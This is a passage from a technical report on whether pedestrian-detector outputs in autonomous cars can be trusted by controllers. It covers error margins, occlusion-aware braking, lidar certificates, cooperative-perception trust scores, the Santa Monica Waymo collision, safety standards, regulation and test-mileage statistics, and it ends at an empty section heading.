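A barrier function then keeps the vehicle's own ellipse away from the larger shapes. A second one ensures that at least one command stays permitted when there are several obstacles. Dong and colleagues tested the controller in numerical simulations. Their coverage theorem applies to one new obstacle measurement, but the controller is meant to avoid collisions throughout a period of driving.

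### The chance of stopping at a crossing

The distance to a pedestrian matters only if the car reacts to her. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2022) therefore calculates the probability that the whole car behaves correctly. In its example, the road is a row of cells with a crossing near the end. The car must stop in the cell just before the crossing if a pedestrian is waiting there, but not if nobody is. It must never stop in an earlier cell.

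Badithela and colleagues first measure the detector's errors on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, separately for different distances. They record the results in confusion matrices, tables that show how often the detector reports each class for each true class. The usual table counts every missed person in a group as an error. They also build one that records only whether the detector found any pedestrian within a range of distances, because one detection is enough to make the car stop for the group.

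They then use these rates in a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of moving from each state to the next. A state consists of the car's cell, its speed and what is really at the crossing. The probability of each move is the total probability of the detector outputs that make the controller choose it. Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the path's probability, and adding the probabilities of all paths that meet the requirements gives the probability of correct behaviour.

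A simplified example shows why both the distance and the controller matter. Suppose the car checks for the woman three times as it approaches, and the detector finds her with probabilities of 60%, 80% and 95%. One controller doesn't store earlier detections and speeds up again after a miss, so it needs a detection at both of the last two checks, one to slow down and one to stop. Its chance of stopping is 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. If testers used the average detection rate of 78% at every distance, they would calculate only 61%. A second controller stores detections and stops the car if the detector finds her at either of the first two checks. Its chance of stopping is 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 92%.

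The second controller also stops more often when no pedestrian is present. If each check has a 5% chance of a false detection, it stops needlessly in 9.75% of approaches, compared with 0.25% for the forgetful controller.

| | Stops for the woman | Stops for nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Forgets, independent errors | 76% | 0.25% |
| Remembers, independent errors | 92% | 9.75% |
| Either controller, errors as closely related as possible | 80% | 5% |

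Badithela's thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* reports a similar conflict between requirements, in which tuning a detector to find as many pedestrians as possible does not always make the whole system safer. The best detector depends on the controller that uses it. The chapter also reports that error tables designed around the controller's decisions give less pessimistic results than the usual tables, and that simulations confirmed the calculated probabilities.

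These probabilities still depend on strong simplifications, including that the pedestrian does not move and that the car has the exact positions of both her and the crossing. Badithela and colleagues also leave out detections of objects that the labellers did not mark, which could make needless stops look rarer than they are. Multiplying the probabilities along a path also treats the errors at successive checks as independent. In the last row of the table, where the same conditions affect every check, the advantage of remembering earlier detections disappears.

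### From one frame to a whole approach

A 1% risk per frame is high for a car. At ten frames per second, the error exceeds the margin once every ten seconds on average. An approach from 40 metres at 50 km/h lasts 2.9 seconds, or 29 frames. If the errors were independent, 25% of approaches would include at least one frame in which the margin was too small.

Real errors, like misses, tend to come in runs, so fewer approaches would contain an error, but each error would last longer. Runs also make the calibration data less useful, because 999 successive frames cover less than two minutes of one drive and may all show the same street, weather and pedestrians.

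One remedy is to treat each approach as a single case and record only its largest error. With 999 recorded approaches, the 990th smallest of these errors is a margin that covers every frame of a new approach with 99% probability, however the frames within an approach depend on each other. But the approaches must still be exchangeable, and using the margin can make new approaches differ from the recorded ones, because a car that brakes earlier spends more time at long range, where position errors may be larger.

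Even then, the 99% is an average over all kinds of approach. Suppose 5% of the calibration cases are from night-time, and the margin fails in 16.2% of those but in only 0.2% of the daytime cases. The overall failure rate is the guaranteed 1%, but the guarantee gives little protection to someone crossing in the dark. An engineer can calculate a separate margin for the night if there are enough night-time errors. Ries and colleagues did this for classes of object instead of times of day, and it improved coverage.

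The 99% is also an average over the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. With 999 errors, about one set in twenty gives a margin that truly fails more than 1.6% of the time. Dong and colleagues include a formula that corrects for this. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 1%, the engineer would use the 995th smallest error instead of the 990th.

### Updating the margin

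A margin, like Zhang's error model, may need updating when conditions change. *CoCoNav*, by Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), continuously adjusts the margin for a robot walking through crowds. It accounts for errors in predicting where pedestrians will walk, but treats their current positions as correct.

The software predicts each pedestrian's path for 12 steps and keeps a separate margin for each step. When the predicted moment arrives, it compares the prediction with the pedestrian's tracked position. In simplified form, the update is

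$$q_{new} = q_{old} + \eta\,(e - \delta)$$

where q is the margin, δ is the accepted failure rate, η sets the speed of the change, and e is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With δ = 1% and η = 0.5 metres, a failure increases the margin by 49.5 centimetres and a success reduces it by half a centimetre. The margin therefore settles where about one prediction in a hundred fails. A second term increases it further if failures accumulate.

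Large margins can leave a controller without any permitted path. Guo and colleagues therefore let model predictive control treat the margins as penalties, then check whether the resulting path keeps the full distance at every step. If it doesn't, the software checks a list of alternatives such as slowing, turning while braking or standing still. If none of them passes, the robot brakes anyway and the software records that it had no certified action. For T steps, the proof gives

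$$\text{share of violations} \leq \delta + r_T + \text{share of steps with a missing pedestrian or no certified action}$$

A violation means that the robot is closer to a pedestrian than the required distance. Unusually, the formula adds missed pedestrians to the risk instead of assuming that they don't occur. If δ is 1%, the tracker loses a relevant pedestrian in 10% of steps, and no action passes the check in another 2%, then the limit is at least 13%.

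The term r<sub>T</sub> falls towards zero very slowly. With the paper's tuning constant C<sub>sat</sub> set to 1 and ten steps per second, it is still about 25% after a minute and 15% after an hour. A smaller C<sub>sat</sub> reduces it in proportion. The bound is therefore most useful over long periods, but a crossing takes seconds. The update also learns from failures, and the first error that exceeds the margin may be the one that leads to a collision.

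Guo and colleagues simulated a 10-by-10-metre area with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians, who walked towards the robot, across its path or in all directions. They ran each of the nine combinations ten times. CoCoNav reached the goal in at least 80% of the runs for every combination and collided in 2 of the 90. With 8 pedestrians walking towards the robot, CoCoNav took 39 seconds on average, while an older method that also updates its margins but treats them as strict constraints took 102 seconds and never arrived within the time limit.

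Ten runs per combination are too few to establish a collision rate. Even with no collisions in ten runs, the true rate could be as high as 26% at a 95% confidence level. CoCoNav's collision rate was 20% in a separate comparison with 8 pedestrians walking in all directions, but 10% with the same kind of crowd in the main results. The method also runs on a real four-legged robot, which uses a camera and lidar to find pedestrians.

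Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the margins ignore perception errors. If a camera places a pedestrian 6 metres too far away throughout an approach, the predictions will still match the later detections, so the software will reduce the margin despite the error.

### Missed detections over a whole journey

The position margins above don't protect a person whom the detector misses, because a miss produces no box and therefore no position error to record. CORE, a system that Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) describe in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, addresses failed detections. It uses a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text, to find areas that a robot should avoid, such as the space around a person or a wet-floor sign. A barrier function then keeps the robot out of those areas.

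The proof limits the probability that the robot ever enters an undetected unsafe area during a journey, so the risk does not grow with each frame. It uses the quantity c/(r + ℓ), where r is the distance to the nearest undetected unsafe area and c and ℓ are constants. This quantity rises as the robot approaches the area and reaches c/ℓ on entry, which is 10 when c = 1 and ℓ = 0.1. Each new image gives the robot another chance to detect the area, which lowers the expected value. If the robot moves slowly enough to keep the expected value at or below 1, then by Ville's inequality the chance that the quantity ever reaches 10 is at most 10%.

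In the worked case, the robot starts with 4 metres of clear space and travels at up to 0.35 metres per second. The model needs about 3 seconds per image, so the robot gets three chances to detect an unsafe area before it could get there. The model identified unsafe areas correctly in about 85% of the test images, but Ravichandran and colleagues use a cautious estimate of 75%. They conclude that at least 90% of journeys will be safe. In simulation, the robot avoided the unsafe area in 28 of 30 runs designed to lead it there. A real robot avoided it in 13 of 15 runs, or 87%. This is slightly below the certified rate, but 15 runs are too few to contradict it.

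The guarantee again depends on whether the misses are independent. Ravichandran and colleagues recognise this, and let the engineer set aside part of the permitted risk for scenes in which detection always fails. They report setting aside a third of it in the main text, but in the appendix they derive the 90% figure with nothing set aside and call this choice "not conservative". If all the misses came from scenes in which the model always fails, the guarantee would drop to 75%.

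A pedestrian detector would have the same problem. If it never detects 2% of pedestrians, perhaps because of their clothes or posture, the chance of missing someone throughout an approach is at least 2%, however many frames it processes.

The proof also relies on the robot being able to stop almost at once. Ravichandran and colleagues write that high-speed driving would need a more detailed model of the vehicle's motion. A car at 50 km/h needs 23 metres to stop. If it first has a clear view of the woman at 40 metres, it can travel about 17 metres before it must brake, which gives the detector 12 frames to find her. If a child steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, the car is too close to stop in time, even if the detector finds the child in the first frame.

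## How can a car protect a pedestrian its own detector has missed?

Suppose the woman at the kerb is standing between two parked vans. The detector reports the vans but not her, so the tracker has no track for her, the car has no trust score to update, and the controller has no avoidance distance to keep. A monitor for missed objects, such as TRIM, might raise an alarm, but it would not give her position.

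A van may block every sensor's view of a pedestrian, so that even a perfect detector would miss her, or the detector may fail to recognise her in plain view. To protect her, the car can slow down wherever someone might be hidden, treat the road as clear only when there is evidence that it is, or use reports from vehicles and roadside sensors that have a different view.

### The Santa Monica collision

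On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left, and was driving through the school zone empty, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, states that the girl ran across the street towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV.

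In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Waymo says the car detected the girl and braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit her. She reported minor injuries and did not need medical transport. According to the NTSB (2026), a Waymo remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

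The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published this account. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 28 January. Fox News reports that the agency is examining whether the car drove cautiously enough so close to a school and young pedestrians. That concerns how the car drove before the girl came into view, when it had no detection of her to score.

In such a case, a small difference in speed can determine whether the car stops in time. Suppose the car took half a second to react and then braked at 6 m/s², though the real values may have differed. Waymo's figures then imply that it travelled about 8 metres between detecting the girl and hitting her, and needed another 0.6 metres to stop. At 26 km/h instead of 27, it would have stopped within the 8 metres. At 50 km/h, it would have hit her at about 48 km/h.

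### Driving as if someone may be hidden

The most cautious rule is to drive slowly enough to stop for anyone who could step out. With the same reaction time and braking, a car travelling at up to 39 km/h can stop for a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead. The limit falls to 19 km/h at 5 metres and 10 km/h at 2 metres. As the car draws level with a parked van, the distance to someone stepping out from behind it shrinks to nothing, so driving at any speed carries some risk.

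Wang, Jia and colleagues, in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, let the designer choose how much. Their method calculates the probability of avoiding a collision, not a trust score. This safety probability, Ψ, is the chance that the car will keep the required distance from everyone over the next few seconds, given only what it can observe. If ε is the accepted risk, the controller has to choose an acceleration u that satisfies

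$$\frac{d\Psi}{dv}\,u + \frac{d\Psi}{dp}\,v \geq -\alpha\bigl(\Psi - (1-\epsilon)\bigr)$$

where p is the car's position and v is its speed. This works like a control barrier function, with the safety probability in place of a distance. Suppose the target is 90%, the current probability is 85% and α(h) is 0.2h. The probability must then rise by at least 1 percentage point per second. If it falls by 1 point for each metre the car advances and by 5 points for each extra metre per second of speed, a car travelling at 8 metres per second has to brake at 1.8 m/s² or more.

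To estimate the probability, Wang and colleagues simulate many drives from each combination of position and speed. In each drive, the car keeps its speed until it can see a pedestrian, then brakes. If 92 of 100 drives end without a collision, the safety probability is 92%. The software stores the results in a table, so the car doesn't have to run the simulations on the road.

Wang and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA simulator. Pedestrians walked out from behind a parked truck at random times and crossed at 1 metre per second, and the car could see them only when it was within 10 metres of their path. The table shows the results of 50 runs per method from one starting condition, with a target of 95%.

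| Method | Runs without a collision | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Safety probability | 98% | 23.5 s |
| Brake whenever there is any risk | 98% | 31.4 s |
| Always stop before crossing | 96% | 28.8 s |
| Plan for the worst hidden pedestrian (OA-MPC) | 90% | 29.2 s |
| Learned driving (TransFuser) | 70% | 19.1 s |
| Constant speed, brake when a pedestrian is visible | 74% | 9.3 s |

From all five starting conditions, the new method was the fastest of those that met the target. In the example above, it still took two and a half times as long as driving at a constant speed. OA-MPC did not avoid every collision, even though it plans for the worst case. Wang and colleagues explain that its model of the car was not perfectly accurate. TransFuser had learned to drive in other scenes, which may explain its poor result.

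The results support the method less firmly than they appear to, because with one collision in 50 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as 9% at a 95% confidence level. A tolerance of 5% would also be far too high on a real street. To reduce it to one in a million, an engineer would have to simulate millions of drives for every combination of position and speed. Wang and colleagues list more efficient risk estimation as future work.

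The safety probability provably stays above the target if it starts there and the controller always satisfies the condition. But the accuracy of that probability depends on the assumptions about how often pedestrians appear. In tests, the car drove differently when those assumptions changed. A model fitted to an ordinary street could badly underestimate the risk outside a school at drop-off time.

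The method also counts a collision at 10 km/h the same as one at 50 km/h. Past a certain point, the simulated car accelerates to get through the crossing sooner, which may make a collision less likely but would make it more severe. Because the simulations assume that the detector finds every pedestrian in view, the method does not protect someone the detector fails to recognise.

### Evidence that the road is clear

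An object list with no pedestrians on it is weak evidence that the road is empty. *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars* (Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a car should have to support its interpretation of the scene with sensor readings, and that the absence of a reading should never count as support.

The main driving system submits a certificate, which is a set of lidar points sorted into objects and ground. A separate program checks the certificate and returns a pass or a fail, not a trust score. This program is much smaller than the main system, so engineers have a realistic chance of verifying it. The lidar can attach a digital signature to each point, which prevents the main system from adding fake points.

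The checker applies five tests:

- The points in each object are close enough together.
- They move at similar velocities.
- Every cell of a grid covering the view ahead contains at least one point.
- Points labelled as ground are at ground height.
- No object is within the car's stopping distance.

Suppose the woman is in plain view and the lidar records 40 points on her coat, but the detector misses her. If the main system leaves these points out, some cells may be empty and the certificate fails. If it labels them as road, they are too high to be road. If it adds them to the van beside her, the gap between her and the van, or her walking speed, can expose the mistake. If it presents them as a separate object, the checker compares her distance with the stopping distance, whether or not the system has identified her as a person.

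However, the grid test requires only one point per cell, so a certificate that leaves out the woman could still pass if her cells also contain points from the road or a wall. The checker also can't protect someone behind a van, because the van's points fill the cells in front of that person.

Guajardo and colleagues tried the checks in CARLA on four scenes: a car following another, a stationary car ahead, a bicycle crossing the road, and two vehicles so close together that the main system did not separate them. In the bicycle scene, which was based on the Tempe crash, the main system sorted the points correctly, and the checker rejected the certificate because the bicycle was too close for the car's speed. That scene tested the distance rule but not the ability to catch a missed person. Guajardo and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates.

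A check can fail needlessly when the lidar hits a surface at a steep angle, because neighbouring points then lie far apart. The checks also don't allow for sensor noise or missing points. Both problems could cause unnecessary braking, especially in rain. Relaxing the checks would reduce this braking but make a small pedestrian easier to miss.

### Reports from other vehicles

A driver coming the other way may have a clear view of someone behind a parked truck. *TruPercept* (Hurl, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) simulated this situation with cars that broadcast their detections to each other. Its trust scores measure how far a car can rely on other vehicles and their reports.

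Each receiver compares a report with its own detections. If it has detected the same object, it uses its own confidence as its rating of the report. If not, it gives a low rating, such as 0. The software weights each rating by how well the receiver can see the reported place, which it estimates from the number of lidar points inside the reported box. For a pedestrian, 40 points count as full visibility, 10 as a quarter and none as zero, so a car whose view is completely blocked doesn't affect the score. If one receiver has full visibility and a confidence of 0.9, and another has a quarter visibility and gives a rating of 0, the report's score is the weighted average, 0.9 / 1.25 = 0.72.

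In the simulated scene, an oncoming car reported a pedestrian hidden behind a truck, but also reported a nonexistent object less than 10 metres in front of the receiving car. The combined reports revealed the pedestrian but also kept the false object, with a lower score. The false object remained because its box contained no lidar points, so the receiving car was treated as unable to see it.

A plausibility check solved this problem. A report is plausible if more than 10% of the lidar points in the direction of the reported object are closer than the object's centre, because something could then be hiding the object. The truck in front of the pedestrian produced such points. The road in front of the invented object was empty, and the laser had passed through the place where the object was supposed to be.

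To test how trust changes over time, Hurl and colleagues repeated this frame 100 times and inserted the false object in the last 50. The oncoming car's trust score fell from 0.81 to 0.15, while the receiving car's stayed at 0.82. With three false objects, the oncoming car's score fell to zero. But a third car, with a trust score of 0.97, could also see the pedestrian and supported the true report.

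The method did much worse in ordinary simulated driving. For pedestrians at all distances, the receiving car's detector had an average precision of 57.3% on its own. Two versions of TruPercept lowered this to 54.0% and 55.0%, and the best raised it only to 58.5%. Hurl and colleagues suspect that the other cars' false detections were partly responsible. Average trust was 0.27 for honest cars, 0.25 for cars with added random errors and 0.13 for malicious ones. The score could therefore identify a persistently malicious car but hardly distinguished cars with added random errors from honest ones.

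### When only one vehicle reports a pedestrian

A report from a single vehicle is easier to judge if other vehicles can see the same place. Hallyburton and Pajic's method, MATE, scores both agents and tracks. An agent's report raises a track's score in proportion to the trust in that agent, and an agent that should be able to see the object but doesn't report it lowers the score in the same way. The track's score then affects the trust in each agent.

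Suppose a car with a trust score of 0.9 reports the woman, and two cars with scores of 0.8 do not. The track starts with one unit of evidence for and one against. If the other two cars can see the place, the track's score after one frame is 1.9 / 4.5 = 0.42. If vans block their view, it is 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66. After ten such frames, with the cars' trust held constant and no forgetting, the score is 0.37 if the other two cars can see the place and 0.91 if they can't.

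This protects a true report about a place nobody else can see, but a false report about the same place would also reach 0.91. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that evidence from a single agent cannot establish whether a track is real. They also warn that several attackers can support each other's false reports.

MATE worked well in simulations with four agents whose views overlapped. When one agent reported stationary objects that did not exist, the method removed 94% of the extra tracking error this caused. When two agents falsely reported moving objects, it identified both agents. When one agent left two real objects out of its reports, trust in that agent quickly fell, and the other agents' reports kept the objects on the shared list.

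A vehicle's own reports can still make its false object look more credible in MATE. SABER, the selective Bayesian estimator in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (October 2026), prevents this by checking each report only against other vehicles' evidence. If q is the probability that the object exists according to the others, the report's weight is

$$w = \lambda\,|2q-1|$$

where λ sets the strength of the update. If the others are almost certain that nobody is there, q might be 0.05 and the weight is 0.9λ, so a false reporter's score drops quickly. If none of them can see the place, q is 0.5 and the weight is zero. SABER then doesn't punish the only witness to a hidden pedestrian, but it can't expose a liar either.

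In simulations with three to five vehicles that shared lists of objects, SABER identified every vehicle that reported a single nonexistent object and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. When the researchers let a vehicle's own reports count as evidence, SABER identified none at the same threshold. That change also lowered the false alarm rate, so the threshold explains part of the difference, but the full version, which excludes those reports, also did better when the researchers adjusted the threshold. A false report that lasts only one or two frames may still end before SABER responds.

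If only one honest vehicle can see the place and another contradicts it, SABER may not be able to tell which is right. The car then has to decide what to do with a doubtful report. *Misbehavior Detection in Uncertainty Aware Object Level Cooperative Perception for Motion Planning* (Redmill and Srinivasan, 2025) scores each source by its consistency with others whose views overlap, and excludes misbehaving vehicles before combining the data. In simulation, this removed an invented vehicle and a vehicle with a wrong estimate of its own position.

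Excluding a report is riskier when it concerns a pedestrian. In the earlier example, slowing gently was better than driving on even if the pedestrian had only a 1% chance of being real. A car could therefore slow gently for an unconfirmed report. But anyone able to send false reports could then slow traffic.

### Too few witnesses and shared blind spots

All these methods need other vehicles that can communicate. Suppose three nearby vehicles have a clear view of the woman, and one in ten vehicles on the road has the equipment. There is a 27% chance that at least one of the three can report her, but only a 2.8% chance that at least two can, so that one confirms the other. Roadside sensors could fill the gap at dangerous crossings, and a sensor on a tall post can often see over a parked van, but they would not cover every street where a child might run out.

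A report also has to arrive in time and put the pedestrian in the right place. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds. An error of one degree in the sender's estimate of its own heading shifts the reported position of a pedestrian 50 metres from the sender by almost a metre. Hurl and colleagues do not model delays or alignment errors between vehicles.

Adding more cars helps less if their detectors all make the same mistake. Cars from one manufacturer may use the same detector, which may miss a person wearing dark clothes or reflective strips from several directions. Suppose three such cars have a clear view of the woman and all miss her, while a car with a different detector reports her. MATE would lower the track's score, and SABER could treat the one correct car as if it were sending false reports.

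## What would it take for perception outputs to be accepted as trusted inputs to control?

The supplier of a wheel-speed sensor can state what the sensor measures, how large its error can be, the temperatures at which that limit holds, and what signal it gives when it fails. Engineers can then design a braking system around the sensor without studying how it works inside. A pedestrian detector rarely comes with comparable information, so the controller's designer has to guess how much to rely on it.

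### What a controller needs from perception

A specification for the woman at the kerb might state that, in dry daylight, the perception system reports a standing or walking pedestrian before the car is within 35 metres, with at most one failure in 100,000 approaches. It might also require the reported distance to be within 1.5 metres of the true distance, and a warning to reach the controller within 0.2 seconds if either limit stops holding. These figures are invented, but a controller could use them directly. At 50 km/h, the car needs the 31.5 metres calculated earlier for a doubtful detection, plus the 2.8 metres it travels before a warning arrives, for a total of 34.3 metres.

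| What the controller needs | What a typical detector supplies |
|---|---|
| A defined quantity, such as the distance to the pedestrian in metres | A box in pixels, a class and a confidence that mixes several kinds of doubt |
| An error limit or a failure rate per approach | Average precision and recall on a set of test images |
| The conditions in which the limit holds | A description of the training and test images |
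| A warning when the limit stops holding | No output at all for a missed pedestrian |

Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, describe a method for closing part of this gap. They developed it in autotech.agil, a German research project with about 40 partner institutions, for prototype vehicles meant to drive without human supervision. The method helps engineers decide which measurements each component should supply about its own performance, but it does not combine the measurements into a trust score.

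In one example, a safety engineer asks for the probability that the detector will miss a pedestrian on a crossing. The car can't measure this while driving, so the detector's developers suggest substitutes, such as disagreement between several networks, the time of day, the weather and the car's speed. They also list possible causes of failure, such as glare, a plastic bag over the lens or an overheating computer, and propose signals that would reveal them, including a yes-or-no flag for impaired perception. If the computer fails completely, it can't send a flag, so separate hardware has to check that it is still running.

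The team records every measurement in a shared log with a description, a unit, a range of possible values and, ideally, its uncertainty. This gives the controller's designer a defined quantity. But Schubert and colleagues leave out the threshold at which a value counts as bad, and they found no simple way to derive how the car should respond. The substitutes can also mislead, as in the stop-sign tests described earlier, where five detectors agreed because hardly any of them reported the sign.

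### What the standards require

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed chip. Its companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers SOTIF hazards, which come from a poor specification or poor performance. It applies to systems that need a correct picture of their surroundings, from emergency braking to full automation. If a working camera and an intact network fail to detect a woman in a dark coat, the miss is a performance insufficiency under ISO 21448.

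ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with AI components whose outputs are not good enough. It describes properties that engineers can use to argue that such a component is safe. It covers machine learning in general but does not focus on the details of deep neural networks, which most pedestrian detectors use. An August 2024 draft of the text has a clause on metrics and threshold design, the step that Schubert and colleagues leave out. ISO plans to revise both documents.

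Under UL 4600, the developer must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe in stated conditions. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains that the argument has to continue throughout the vehicle's life and that the standard does not prescribe any technology. UL also notes that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk.

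A developer can attach safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives two examples: the number of pedestrians a single sensor channel fails to detect and the number of collisions. Counting missed detections can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Herd and Heinemann's runtime confidence, described earlier, uses indicators like these to update a claim while the car drives.

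*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for highly automated cars and presents UL 4600 and ISO 5083 as complements. A developer who follows all four standards still has to choose and justify an acceptable miss rate.

### What regulators require

Regulators mostly assess the whole car rather than the connection between its perception and its controller. In the United States, NHTSA adopted the braking standard FMVSS 127 in May 2024. It requires new cars and light trucks to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them automatically at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), as Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. NHTSA estimated that the standard, which also covers collisions between vehicles, would save at least 360 lives a year.

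On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for major manufacturers to meet its automatic emergency braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that preliminary tests of 2025 models found problems at high speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary. The carmakers' association sued in early 2025 to block the standard. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, the association calls the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology and singles out the requirement to avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 62 mph (100 km/h).

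FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that the proposal also includes procedures to verify that a braking system can detect its own malfunction and alert the driver. A controller needs a similar warning. But a detector that misses someone in the dark may be working as designed, so a malfunction check would not necessarily reveal the miss.

A United Nations forum approved the first global rules for driverless cars in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management, use credible test methods and monitor their cars on the road. They must also show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that the draft rules emphasised a safety case instead of a single performance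 limit. The safety case must cover the entire driving task, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

Also in June 2026, NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles and proposed new brake rules for cars without pedals. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that testers would measure such a car's stopping distance from the moment its software sends the braking command. This leaves out the distance the car travels before it detects a pedestrian, so a car with a very slow detector could pass the test.

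### How much testing a low failure rate takes

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a dangerous detection failure in each hour, independently of other hours. The chance that it drives n hours without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, or about e<sup>−pn</sup>. After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

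$$e^{-pn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the target is at most one failure in 10 million hours, the developer needs 30 million test hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day would take just over eight years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. An hour contains 36,000 frames at ten frames per second, but the developer can't count them as separate tests, because errors persist from one frame to the next.

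*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that validating automated motorway driving may require 6.62 billion kilometres of tests. If no failure occurred over that distance, the tests would show a rate of at most one failure in 2.2 billion kilometres.

Staging dangerous encounters takes much less time. If a pedestrian enters the car's path once in 100 hours of normal driving, the same target allows one failure in 100,000 encounters, and 300,000 encounters without a failure would be enough. A simulator running one encounter per minute would take 5,000 hours. But the result applies to the road only if the simulated people, clothes, weather and sensor noise are realistic, which is hard to check for events as rare as one in 100,000.

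### Updates and unfamiliar places

The calculation assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Retraining can change parameters throughout a network, so a new version may miss different pedestrians than the old one did. If the developer of the 1,000 cars releases a new version every six weeks, each version accumulates only 420,000 hours. Even with no failures in that time, the developer could show only that the failure rate is at most one in 140,000 hours, about 70 times the target.

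The developer can recover some of the old evidence by running the new version on earlier recordings. This shows which recorded pedestrians it detects, but not how the car would have driven. If the new version had braked earlier, the camera would have recorded different images from then on.

Moving to a new place weakens the evidence in a similar way. Suppose only 1% of the 30 million hours involved snow. Those 300,000 hours can show only that the failure rate in snow is below one in 100,000 hours, a limit 100 times the target. A company expanding to a snowy city would not see this in its overall record.

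### A continuous score

One response to these changes is to estimate, while the car drives, whether the evidence from testing still applies. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose this for an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. Their score measures confidence that the assumptions behind a safety proof hold, including assumptions about the vehicle's perception.

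These assumptions include a limited error in the distance to obstacles, no missed obstacles and no false detections. A monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and the software combines the ones that matter at that moment. For instance, if the vehicle has not detected an obstacle, it could have missed one, but it can't have a false detection. The paper's formula swaps these two cases, but its explanation describes them correctly.

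The combined score is meant to be a lower limit on the chance that the mission is safe, because a violated assumption doesn't always cause a collision. Suppose four relevant assumptions hold with probabilities of 99%, 98%, 97% and 95%. The chance that all four hold is 89% if no two violations coincide, and 95% if they coincide as much as possible. Ruchkin and colleagues warn that violations coincide, since murky water can cause both a missed obstacle and a wrong distance.

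In a car, such a score could trigger gentle slowing when confidence drops slightly, which does little harm even if the score is wrong. But Ruchkin and colleagues describe monitors they planned to build, and they do not specify how the vehicle should react when confidence falls. An engineer would also have to show that a score of 0.999 means at most one failure in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, this takes 3,000 independent cases with that score and no failures.

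### Fixed thresholds and a fallback

The Connected Dependability Cage checks the reliability of the car's own perception using alarms with fixed limits, not a trust score. Its first monitor compares the object lists from several networks, but only within a zone around the car that depends on speed, steering and braking distance, because mismatches further away would cause too many needless alarms. If the lists differ too much in an object's class, distance or size, the monitor raises an alarm and the software excludes the network that disagrees with the majority.

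The second monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. If it doesn't, the car is supposed to switch to a simpler program that does not use machine learning. This program groups lidar points that are close together and fits shapes to the groups, such as a rectangle for a vehicle and a cylinder for a pedestrian. The car can also make an emergency stop or hand over to a remote operator.

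Aslam and colleagues tried both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they placed a box on the road with a poster of a car on it. The camera network classified it as a truck, the lidar network gave it no class, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. Two networks can't form a majority when they disagree, so this test did not show whether voting works. Stopping was right whichever network was correct, because the box was a real obstacle.

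In the other test, a person lay in the road. The second monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, and the car stopped. Aslam and colleagues then retrained the network on the recording. The network then recognised the person, so the monitor no longer triggered a stop, which left braking to the planner. The test did not examine the planner or show whether retraining had made the network worse at detecting other people.

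The tests show that the alarms can work in a real car, but they give no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Aslam and colleagues did not test the switch to the simpler program. That program might have trouble with the person in the road, since a cylinder sized for a standing pedestrian may not fit someone lying down.

Fixed limits are easier to test than a continuous score, because an engineer can check each limit with inputs just above and just below it. But they make the car react the same way to a small excess and a large one. The first monitor also raises no alarm if every network misses the woman at the kerb, because their lists then agree.

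### Independent channels

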